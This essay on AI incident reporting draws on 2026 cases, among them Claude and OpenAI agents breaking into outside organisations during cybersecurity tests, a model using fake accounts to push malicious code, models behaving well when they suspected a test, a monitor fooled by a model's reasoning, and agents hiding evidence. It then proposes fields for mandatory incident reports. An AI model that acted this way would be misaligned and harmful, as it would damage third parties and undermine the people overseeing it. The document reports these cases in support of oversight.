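The value of such a feature depends on how often misleading companies can copy it. Suppose a reader thinks a company is as likely to be candid as misleading, and that candid companies give an exact count of victims 80% of the time while misleading ones do so 20% of the time. If this company gives an exact count, the chance that it is candid rises from 50% to 80%. If misleading companies learned to give exact counts 60% of the time, the chance would rise only to 57%.

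Four tests rely on features that are hard to copy.

| Test | What to look for | Why it is hard to fake | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable particulars | Dates, named systems, counts with a denominator | A single contrary record can prove an exact figure wrong | The company can be exact about the wrong thing, as Ferrow was about Northgate |
| Admissions against interest | Facts that help critics, regulators or people suing | The company pays for them in lawsuits and lost customers | A small confession can distract from a larger fault |
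| Dated corrections | The old claim, the new one and the date of the change | The company leaves proof that it was wrong | It can correct trifles and leave the main claim alone |
| Evidence held by someone else | Records kept by a victim, a supplier or an investigator | The company cannot edit them | The holder may not have noticed anything, or may not be free to speak |

US courts reason about admissions in a similar way. They usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. But if the speaker is unavailable to testify, they can accept a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The statement must have been damaging when the speaker made it. By the same logic, a company's admission is worth less if a newspaper was about to publish the fact anyway.

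### Anthropic searches its own tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

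Anthropic gave many details that outsiders could check. It reported six runs, four against the same organisation. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. PyPI's security systems removed it, so the registry had a record that Anthropic didn't control.

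The post also went against Anthropic's own interests. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, and neither had Irregular, which had built the tests, so Anthropic could probably have kept them secret for some time. Instead it got headlines such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

The figure of 141,006 is less informative than it looks because it counts all the runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic did not say in the post how many of them had a live connection. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but if only a thousand of those runs were connected, the rate among them would be one in 167.

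Anthropic ended the post by commending OpenAI for its report, then listed four ways its own incidents were different. Benoit would call this differentiation, and it is the least careful part of the post. Anthropic wrote that it had found the incidents through "a proactive review". Nobody had forced it to search, but it had already explained that it was responding to OpenAI's disclosure. It also wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but earlier in the post it had said it was still trying to reach one of the three, so it can hardly have known what that organisation had noticed.

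### The fourth incident

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed several of its July claims.

| Subject | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment | Two forms of misalignment, in test environments wrongly connected to the internet |
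| What Claude believed | That the real systems were part of a simulation | Its reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it |
| The newest model, which stopped its attack | A reason for cautious optimism | It may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most repeat runs |

The last three rows undermine two of the four differences from OpenAI that Anthropic listed in July. Anthropic acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identified the old claim, withdrew it and explained the mistake. Its correction to the July post, dated 3 August, fixed only the name of the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

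Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because the AI agent it used to find the relevant records overlooked a batch. Staff found the batch in August while assembling files for METR, the research group that had helped investigate OpenAI. Preparing for an outside inspection therefore made the count more accurate before METR had investigated anything. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* credits the discovery to a wider scan in its headline, but Anthropic says it ran the much wider search afterwards.

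That search covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic's search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on the method. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four only about 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>), so Anthropic's was probably better than that. But a search with an 80% chance would find all four 41% of the time and still miss about a fifth of the unknown incidents. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find, and Anthropic's staff designed the search knowing what those incidents looked like.

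The phrase about severity limits the scope by leaving out milder cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) had mentioned that models had used various misconfigurations in the company's internal test environments without compromising anything outside them.

Anthropic made its most damaging admissions in these later documents. In August it said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and that staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In September it said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

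These admissions may harm Anthropic less than they would another developer, because alarming findings support its argument that the industry should slow down together. In the September assessment, it cited the difficulty of testing models as a reason to do so. Even so, the failure of the release checks would not reassure a customer deciding whether to trust Claude.

### When someone else ran the test

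The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own incident report on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the Institute's 43 test runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

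Nine in 43 is 21%, thousands of times higher than Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests and models differed and the Institute counted a broader range of conduct. But the Institute's result is much easier to interpret, because the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model could reach real systems in all 43 runs.

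Allowing internet access was also the Institute's main mistake. This was standard practice in its cyber tests at the time, and the Institute has since stopped it. A tester that reports on its own test has the same reasons to play down its mistakes as a developer does. Here, though, Anthropic also studied the transcripts, so each organisation could contradict the other.

In October, Anthropic and the Institute published separate analyses at the same time. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer Claude models behaved better. Anthropic had suggested in September that improved training was the reason. The Institute found that the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. A reader with only Anthropic's analysis would have had less reason to doubt the more flattering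 explanation. However, Anthropic had raised the same doubt about its own simulations, so the Institute did not uncover something the company had hidden.

The Institute also said that the incident caused no harm. The developer the model targeted is in a good position to dispute that.

### Meta and Google

Irregular says it told all four of its affected clients about the problem in late July, so how long each company took to disclose it is informative. Meta acknowledged a break-in by early August, after Anthropic had publicly described the faulty tests. Google waited until September, when *The Wall Street Journal* was already asking about the incident, so its confirmation deserves little credit as an admission.

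Google justified its earlier silence partly by saying that Gemini had stopped on its own. Anthropic made a similar claim in July about its newest model, and later found that the model usually continued when researchers repeated the run. To check Google's claim, outsiders would need the transcripts, more test runs or the three companies' own logs.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders much more access than that after the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July it reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

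| Term | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI | The agents' activity in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its planned repairs |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
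| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Any power to compel an answer |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | The research model that made up the other 95% |
| Money | About $400,000 in free computing credits | A fee, which METR's policy forbids |
| Text | The right to describe the inquiry's general scope and terms | The final decision on publishing other confidential information |

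The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

That question had a useful answer. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. But the answer also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI to the test, and the investigators had no matching question about how well OpenAI's staff had supervised the test. METR had previously proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen during training, but neither question was in scope.

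OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on their third and last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from every agent that a simple search had linked to the message board.

METR and Redwood then tested whether anything important was still missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back many agents' transcripts, many of the sampled messages would have had no matching transcript.

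The check is limited because both sets of records came from OpenAI. Before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out.

METR and Redwood disclosed problems with their own investigation, against their own interest. They had only six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. One AI tool they used missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their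 warning that this dependence on AI could weaken their findings.

### The redaction summary statement

The investigators wrote at the top of their report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR calls this a redaction summary statement. Without one, readers can't tell a complete report from one with the worst parts removed.

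The exception covers redactions that the investigators marked in the text. OpenAI removed some figures and some context about how the main model had been trained and used. It also limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

The words "our conclusions" limit the assurance to the seven questions. A regulator could care a great deal about who approved the restart of testing on 7 July, even if the name affected none of those conclusions. The assurance also can't cover records the investigators never saw, and it doesn't cover wording. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on their draft.

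METR and Redwood also had to judge what counted as important. Readers have some evidence that METR will publish an unfavourable statement. METR wrote of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of that assessment know how much to take on trust, and can give more weight to the milder statement about OpenAI.

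### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the data and the computing credits, and could remove confidential passages. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one, and the investigators worked carefully on a subject the company had already narrowed.

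The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions but did not list the choices affected, so readers cannot correct for the influence.

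In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues more broadly against relying on METR. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has at the company. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

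In OpenAI's favour, it widened the investigators' access twice when they asked for more. The original plan was for two days. The extra visits gave the investigators several times as many transcripts and led them to revise their report substantially. A company that mainly wanted a quick endorsement would have had little reason to invite them back. OpenAI also let them publish a different explanation of the attack from the one it had given in July.

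Some readers learned more from the outside report than from OpenAI's own. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had reflected little on its decisions or safety culture, but was astonished by what METR and Redwood had found.

Both sides have a good case because they are discussing different things. The inquiry provides strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but almost none about whether OpenAI's staff behaved responsibly, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that. They also had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication, so OpenAI cannot say they checked it.

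### Examples the public could not see

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn from evidence that a company withholds from everyone else. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long report on the risks of its models. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and admitted that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists other awkward disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

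The public version of Anthropic's risk report would have done well on the test of admissions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the assessment METR made after reading the internal version. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

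Readers could not have discovered those examples from the public version, however closely they read it. That version could include damaging admissions and still make the monitoring seem better than it was.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. That applies only to the review, and the public still cannot see the examples. But readers have a reason to believe what Jurkovic and colleagues say about the examples, since the reviewers were criticising a company that could have stopped them from publishing. Their review has a narrower basis than the inquiry at OpenAI in one respect, because they worked from Anthropic's written report and did not examine the transcripts.

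The public and internal versions also differed on the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was probably true, but it gave readers a firm upper limit that the company itself was unsure of.

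METR had better access for its own study of that question. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could always disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

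### What a crash investigator can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and some other transport accidents, has powers that METR lacks, though it has no authority over AI laboratories. It can enter a crash site, take custody of the wreckage and recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Congress pays for its work. The airline does not choose which days or questions the NTSB examines, and cannot cancel an investigation that is going badly.

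The NTSB still needs the companies' help, because few outsiders know an engine as well as its manufacturer. Under its party system, it can invite the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer, the pilots' union and others with technical knowledge to join an investigation as parties. Their experts help collect and check the facts under the NTSB's direction. Parties may not send lawyers to represent them, and victims' families and insurers cannot be parties. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB's staff do the analysis and its board members decide the probable cause.

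A manufacturer's engineers might try to steer attention away from their own product. The party system limits this partly by including organisations with opposing interests, such as the airline and the union, which have reasons to object. METR and Redwood worked with OpenAI alone. Under a party system, Hugging Face could have questioned OpenAI's account during the investigation, and so could JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited.

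Parties also agree not to release information from the investigation without the NTSB's approval. In April 2018 the agency removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information before investigators checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The rule stops a company from spreading a favourable version of events first, but it can also delay warnings. OpenAI told the public about its agents one day after identifying them, whereas the NTSB often takes weeks to publish a preliminary report and a year or more for the final one.

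The NTSB withholds some evidence too. Congress forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, for example, although it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. Congress set that limit in advance for every airline, so an airline can't choose after a crash to withhold the passages that embarrass it.

The NTSB cannot fine anyone or force a company to follow its recommendations. US law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear its conclusions. OpenAI had no comparable protection when it let METR and Redwood publish, and California sued it less than three months later.

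## What should every AI incident report be required to contain?

The law required so little that Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of what went into their reports on the 2026 break-ins. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation.

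The US government is working out what to ask for. In October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They would have seven days to report and could face fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

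Set questions are more useful than a deadline alone, which does not prevent half-truths. Ferrow could send officials its sentence about Northgate within an hour. But if a form has a box for the number of clinics affected, Ferrow must give the number, say it doesn't know, leave the box empty or lie. Anyone can see an empty box, and a lie is easier to punish than a half-truth.

### What the existing proposals ask for

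The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a form for reporting AI incidents, meant for use worldwide. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes for classifying AI systems, AI incidents and product recalls. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added nineteen to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date, the system's name and version, its developer, the number of people affected and the action taken are all optional.

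Ferrow could fill in all seven mandatory fields and still repeat its half-truth about Northgate. It would describe the deletion at one clinic, name its agent as the direct cause, attach its own post as supporting material, and tick "incident" and "economic/property". The form would not require it to mention the other eleven clinics.

The OECD requires only seven fields because it wants anyone to be able to submit a report, including a victim who cannot know which version of a model caused the harm. Perset and colleagues say that other users of the framework can make more criteria mandatory, and that policymakers may want more from organisations with privileged access. The seven fields suit a public database better than a developer's report on its own model.

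*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a list for compulsory reporting that draws on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The list includes start and end dates, the safeguards already in place, the number of people exposed, and technical documents about the model and its training data. Companies would also have to report near misses, where luck or someone's intervention prevented harm. But the dates are those of the first and last known events, so a company would not have to say when it noticed the incident. The paper mentions a US government recommendation to track how long companies take to respond, which nobody can calculate without knowing when the company noticed.

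Arnold and Llerena come closest to asking what OpenAI's staff knew. Their questions after the Hugging Face break-in included how OpenAI had detected it, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the company had alerted the victims. The table compares these three proposals with ten items that would have prevented evasions described earlier.

| Item | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Arnold and Llerena |
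|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the first internal signal, and who received it | No | No | Delay before detection; earlier similar incidents |
| How the incident came to light, and who found it | No | No | How the company detected it |
| Counting rule and denominator | Number affected (optional) | Number exposed; frequency of harm | No |
| Systems and versions | Optional | Yes | How they differed from public models |
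| Safeguards switched off | No | Safeguards in place beforehand | How they differed from those on public models |
| Effects on outsiders, and when they learned of them | Groups affected (optional) | People and organisations affected, without the date they learned | How quickly the company alerted them |
| What nobody examined | No | No | Remaining uncertainties |
| Who could edit the text | No | No | No |
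| Dated corrections | No | No | A fuller report later |
| Remedies, with owners and deadlines | Actions taken (optional) | The company's response | Plans for restarting tests safely |

METR proposes an investigation rather than a form in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which METR's list of posts dates to 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. The answers would reveal much more about the model than any form could, but less about the people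 supervising it.

### What each item would prevent

The form should require the time of the first signal that anyone in the company received, even if that person misread it, and the recipient's job. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the message board when the leaders of the July response did not. A company that must report the first signal cannot begin its account on the day its executives understood the problem. OpenAI would have had to look for the 27 June alert before publishing its July post, or explain afterwards why it had missed it.

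The same question would help with a stranger case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Hoefer writes that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but submitted the real one on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The date when someone at Anthropic first noticed the May applications would show whether the company could have prevented the ones in August.

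Every report should be required to say who found the incident. Under that rule, OpenAI's claim that it "discovered this anomalous activity internally" could not have covered both its own discovery and Hugging Face's. The answer should be short, such as "the victim told us" or "an automated alert", because a longer account can raise readers' trust without telling them much more, as the experiments on stealing thunder showed.

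A counting rule states what the company treats as one incident. If Irregular had written that it counted faults, readers would have known that "not materially separate" did not refer to the number of victims. Companies should also give two denominators, the number of cases they searched and the number of those in which the incident could have happened. Anthropic gave only the first when it reported 141,006 test runs. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers define incidents in advance, which would make it harder to choose a flattering rule after seeing the results.

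Every report should give the model's name and version, which would have settled what OpenAI meant by "pre-release". It should also list any safeguards that staff had switched off, which makes it harder to present the incident as a machine rebelling. Arnold and Llerena explain that OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking on the company's public products. This is partly reassuring, because customers use a version with the filters on, but it also shows that a human decision mattered.

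The question about outsiders should cover every organisation the model entered, so that a company can't limit its answer to "customers". The company should also have to say when each organisation learned of the intrusion. Google could have answered without naming the three companies that Gemini broke into.

Companies should say which dates, machines and records they did not examine. Hugging Face partly did this when it limited a finding to the machines it had checked. METR did so more fully, giving the dates it had covered at OpenAI and the subjects it had left out. Companies now also need to say whether the AI agents could have altered the records. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

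An incident report should include a sentence on who could edit the text, so that readers can tell whether a client, supplier or lawyer had a say in it. Irregular's readers, for example, would have learned whether its customers approved the phrase "all relevant customers".

For each correction, the company should give the old claim, the new one and the date. If Cruise had been required to state "no corrections since 3 October", someone there would have had to reread the earlier report instead of writing that there were no updates.

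An incident report should give a date for each remedy and identify the person responsible, if only by job title. Otherwise promised work, such as Irregular's unpublished white paper, can stay "in preparation" indefinitely.

### First notice, full report and confidential annex

No company can supply all ten items in three days. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if the deadline assumes the company has already found the root cause. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so it has an interest in lenient deadlines. But people without that interest have reached a similar conclusion. Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)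 and suggested that companies report severe incidents soon after discovery and add details later. Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first when a fast report would interfere with containing the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

The items could be divided as follows. The deadlines are a matter of judgement, although 72 hours matches New York's law and 60 days is close to the EU Code's limit for a final report.

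| | First notice | Full report | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Regulator and public | Regulator and public | Regulator and outside investigators |
| Deadline | 72 hours after anyone at the company discovers the incident | 60 days after the company contains it, with monthly updates until then | Same day as the full report |
| Contents | First signal; who found the incident; systems; safeguards switched off; known effects on outsiders; what remains unchecked; date of the next update | Final answers to the same questions; counting rule and denominators; limits of the search; who could edit the text; corrections; remedies | Unrepaired flaws; names of victims and employees; instructions given to the model; full records of its actions; details of its training |

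Ferrow could have used these forms after its model entered Larch's database. Its first notice, on 3 June, might have read:

> "On 1 June our unreleased model F-3 entered another company's database during a test. At 14:10 an automated alert reached an on-call engineer, who took it for a false alarm. A security engineer found the intrusion in our logs on 2 June, and we told the company that afternoon. We had switched off the filter that stops the model from attacking computers. Our logs show no copying of data, but we have not seen the other company's logs. We have checked 1 of 60 test runs and will report on the rest by 17 June."

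The full report might include this passage:

> "We count as an incident any test run in which a model entered a system that Ferrow does not own. We found 2 in 60 runs. The model had internet access in 22 of the 60. Correction, 9 June: we wrote that our logs showed no copying of data. The other company's logs show that F-3 copied 300 records. We did not examine tests from before April, because we had deleted their logs. Our lawyers could edit this text. The head of testing will disconnect all test machines from the internet by 15 July."

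And the annex:

> "The company is Larch. The supplier has not yet fixed the flaw that F-3 used, which we describe on page 2. We attach the instructions we gave the model, the complete records of both runs, and the names of the two engineers."

The first notice is longer and much more embarrassing than the two sentences Ferrow actually posted. It also contains a reassurance that turned out to be wrong, but Ferrow had told readers which logs it relied on.

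Investigators need the annex because they can seldom tell from public material why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning. Some of these records contain people's private information. For instance, to find out why an AI office assistant leaked a document, investigators might have to read its user's email.

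A company can also easily hide things in an annex, so the public report should list what kinds of information the annex contains, why each is secret, and when that reason will expire. For example, Ferrow should publicly describe the flaw once the supplier has repaired it. Someone must also be able to check the annex. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams.

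These forms are written for developers who have the records, but developers don't have them when people download and run models themselves. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting partly for this reason. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, its victims would probably have to supply most of the facts.

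### What would it cost?

Early reports will contain mistakes. Hugging Face guessed wrongly about the model behind its intrusion, but the error did little harm because the company had presented it as a guess. Penalising every error would encourage companies to fill their first notices with vague wording such as "may" and "a limited number". The law could instead excuse a mistake if the company had said what it was unsure of and corrected the mistake promptly.

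Legal exposure is a more serious drawback. The time of the first signal would help a plaintiff's lawyer show how long the company failed to act. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear those records will turn up in court. Asking about early alerts could therefore lead to fewer alerts. Regulators could limit this by requiring companies to keep monitoring records for a fixed period, and by treating "we have no record" as grounds for investigation.

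The risks of helping attackers and exposing trade secrets are easier to deal with. A company can move an unrepaired flaw or a training method to the annex and still publish its dates, counts and corrections. Denominators are the main exception, because competitors may learn something about a developer's research from the number of test runs. The developer could instead publish a range, such as 50,000 to 100,000, which would still let readers estimate a rate.

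The hardest problem to avoid is that companies may stop looking for incidents. Suppose Ferrow expects to lose $3 million in lawsuits and customers if it reports an incident. If it keeps quiet, it sees a 10% chance that outsiders will find out, which it expects would cost it $10 million. Silence costs it $1 million on average, so it would rather not search its logs. It would change its mind if legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, or if the chance of discovery rose to 40%, which would raise the average cost of silence to $4 million. The example leaves out the value of finding and fixing the fault, which gives even an unprotected company some reason to look.

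Companies can also avoid reporting by exploiting the definition of an incident. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data, which let companies stay silent even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers facing vague rules on safety defects gave US regulators misleading answers and denied that problems concerned safety. In one case, the carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same problems.

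The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad definitions would overwhelm officials with minor reports and discourage voluntary warnings. It would let companies share near misses voluntarily, whereas Dixon and Frase would require companies to report them. One compromise is to require a report whenever a model enters an outside system or evades its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed, and to keep reporting of other near misses voluntary. Anthropic's visa applications would then be reportable, even though nothing resulted from them.

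### Does protection from punishment raise reporting?

Aviation is the usual model for that voluntary channel. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA, which cannot punish anyone in the industry. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. This kind of conditional protection from penalties is called a safe harbour.

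The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say it has revealed hazards that no other source had shown. But the total doesn't show how many of those reports people would have made without protection. Wei and Heim also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. That supports the idea that protection increases reporting, though people don't always do what they say they would in a survey.

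A railway version of the system, also run by NASA, is evidence against it. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Some railways are much larger than others, so we can't tell from this what share of railway workers could take part. Still, confidentiality and a trusted administrator were clearly not enough to persuade most companies to join.

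AI developers may be even harder to persuade. They compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. ASRS mainly protects individuals, who are hard to identify among thousands of colleagues, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced models. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about agents that attacked an AI platform would not have concealed much. Anonymity could do more for an engineer at OpenAI, which is a reason to open the channel to employees as well as companies.

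The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples or figures. The forum also asks that sharing information not trigger a duty to report. That is reasonable for an early warning, but a company should not be able to keep a break-in from the public by telling its competitors first.

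Aviation has voluntary reporting, but airlines must also report certain accidents. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the threat of a fine discourages the frankness that learning requires. They propose separate systems for the two purposes. For AI, that would mean a protected channel for near misses and compulsory public reports for serious incidents.

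A narrower safe harbour could still apply to the compulsory reports. It could protect a company from fines for incidents it discovered itself and reported on time, and for errors it corrected. It should not cover answers the company knew were false or incomplete, or stop victims from suing. Anthropic would have qualified for the three incidents it reported in July, but Cruise would not have for a crash report that left out the dragging.

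### Which items rest on evidence?

The best evidence that companies answer compulsory questions comes from the Maryland breach notices that Zou, Danino and colleagues studied. Maryland required companies to list the types of data exposed but not the date of the breach, and companies gave the types much more often. The requirement may not explain the whole difference, because the date may have been harder to establish. The paltering experiments' finding about direct questions offers indirect support, since a form is a list of direct questions.

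A question does not guarantee an honest answer, as Cruise's crash report showed, but it leaves a company with less excuse for an omission.

The evidence for the individual items is uneven.

| Support | Items |
|---|---|
| The missing fact gave readers a false or badly incomplete picture in at least one case from 2026 | First signal; who found the incident; counting rule and denominator; effects on outsiders; what nobody examined |
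| Some support from cases, but readers lost less or the company volunteered the fact | Systems and versions; safeguards switched off; dated corrections |
| Mostly judgement | Who could edit the text; remedies with owners and deadlines |

METR admitted that its relations with AI companies had affected its drafting, which is evidence that outside pressure can shape a report, but not that readers could better judge a report if they knew who could edit it. The main argument for including both items in the last row is that they are easy to provide. Even the items in the first row are supported only by incidents that became known.

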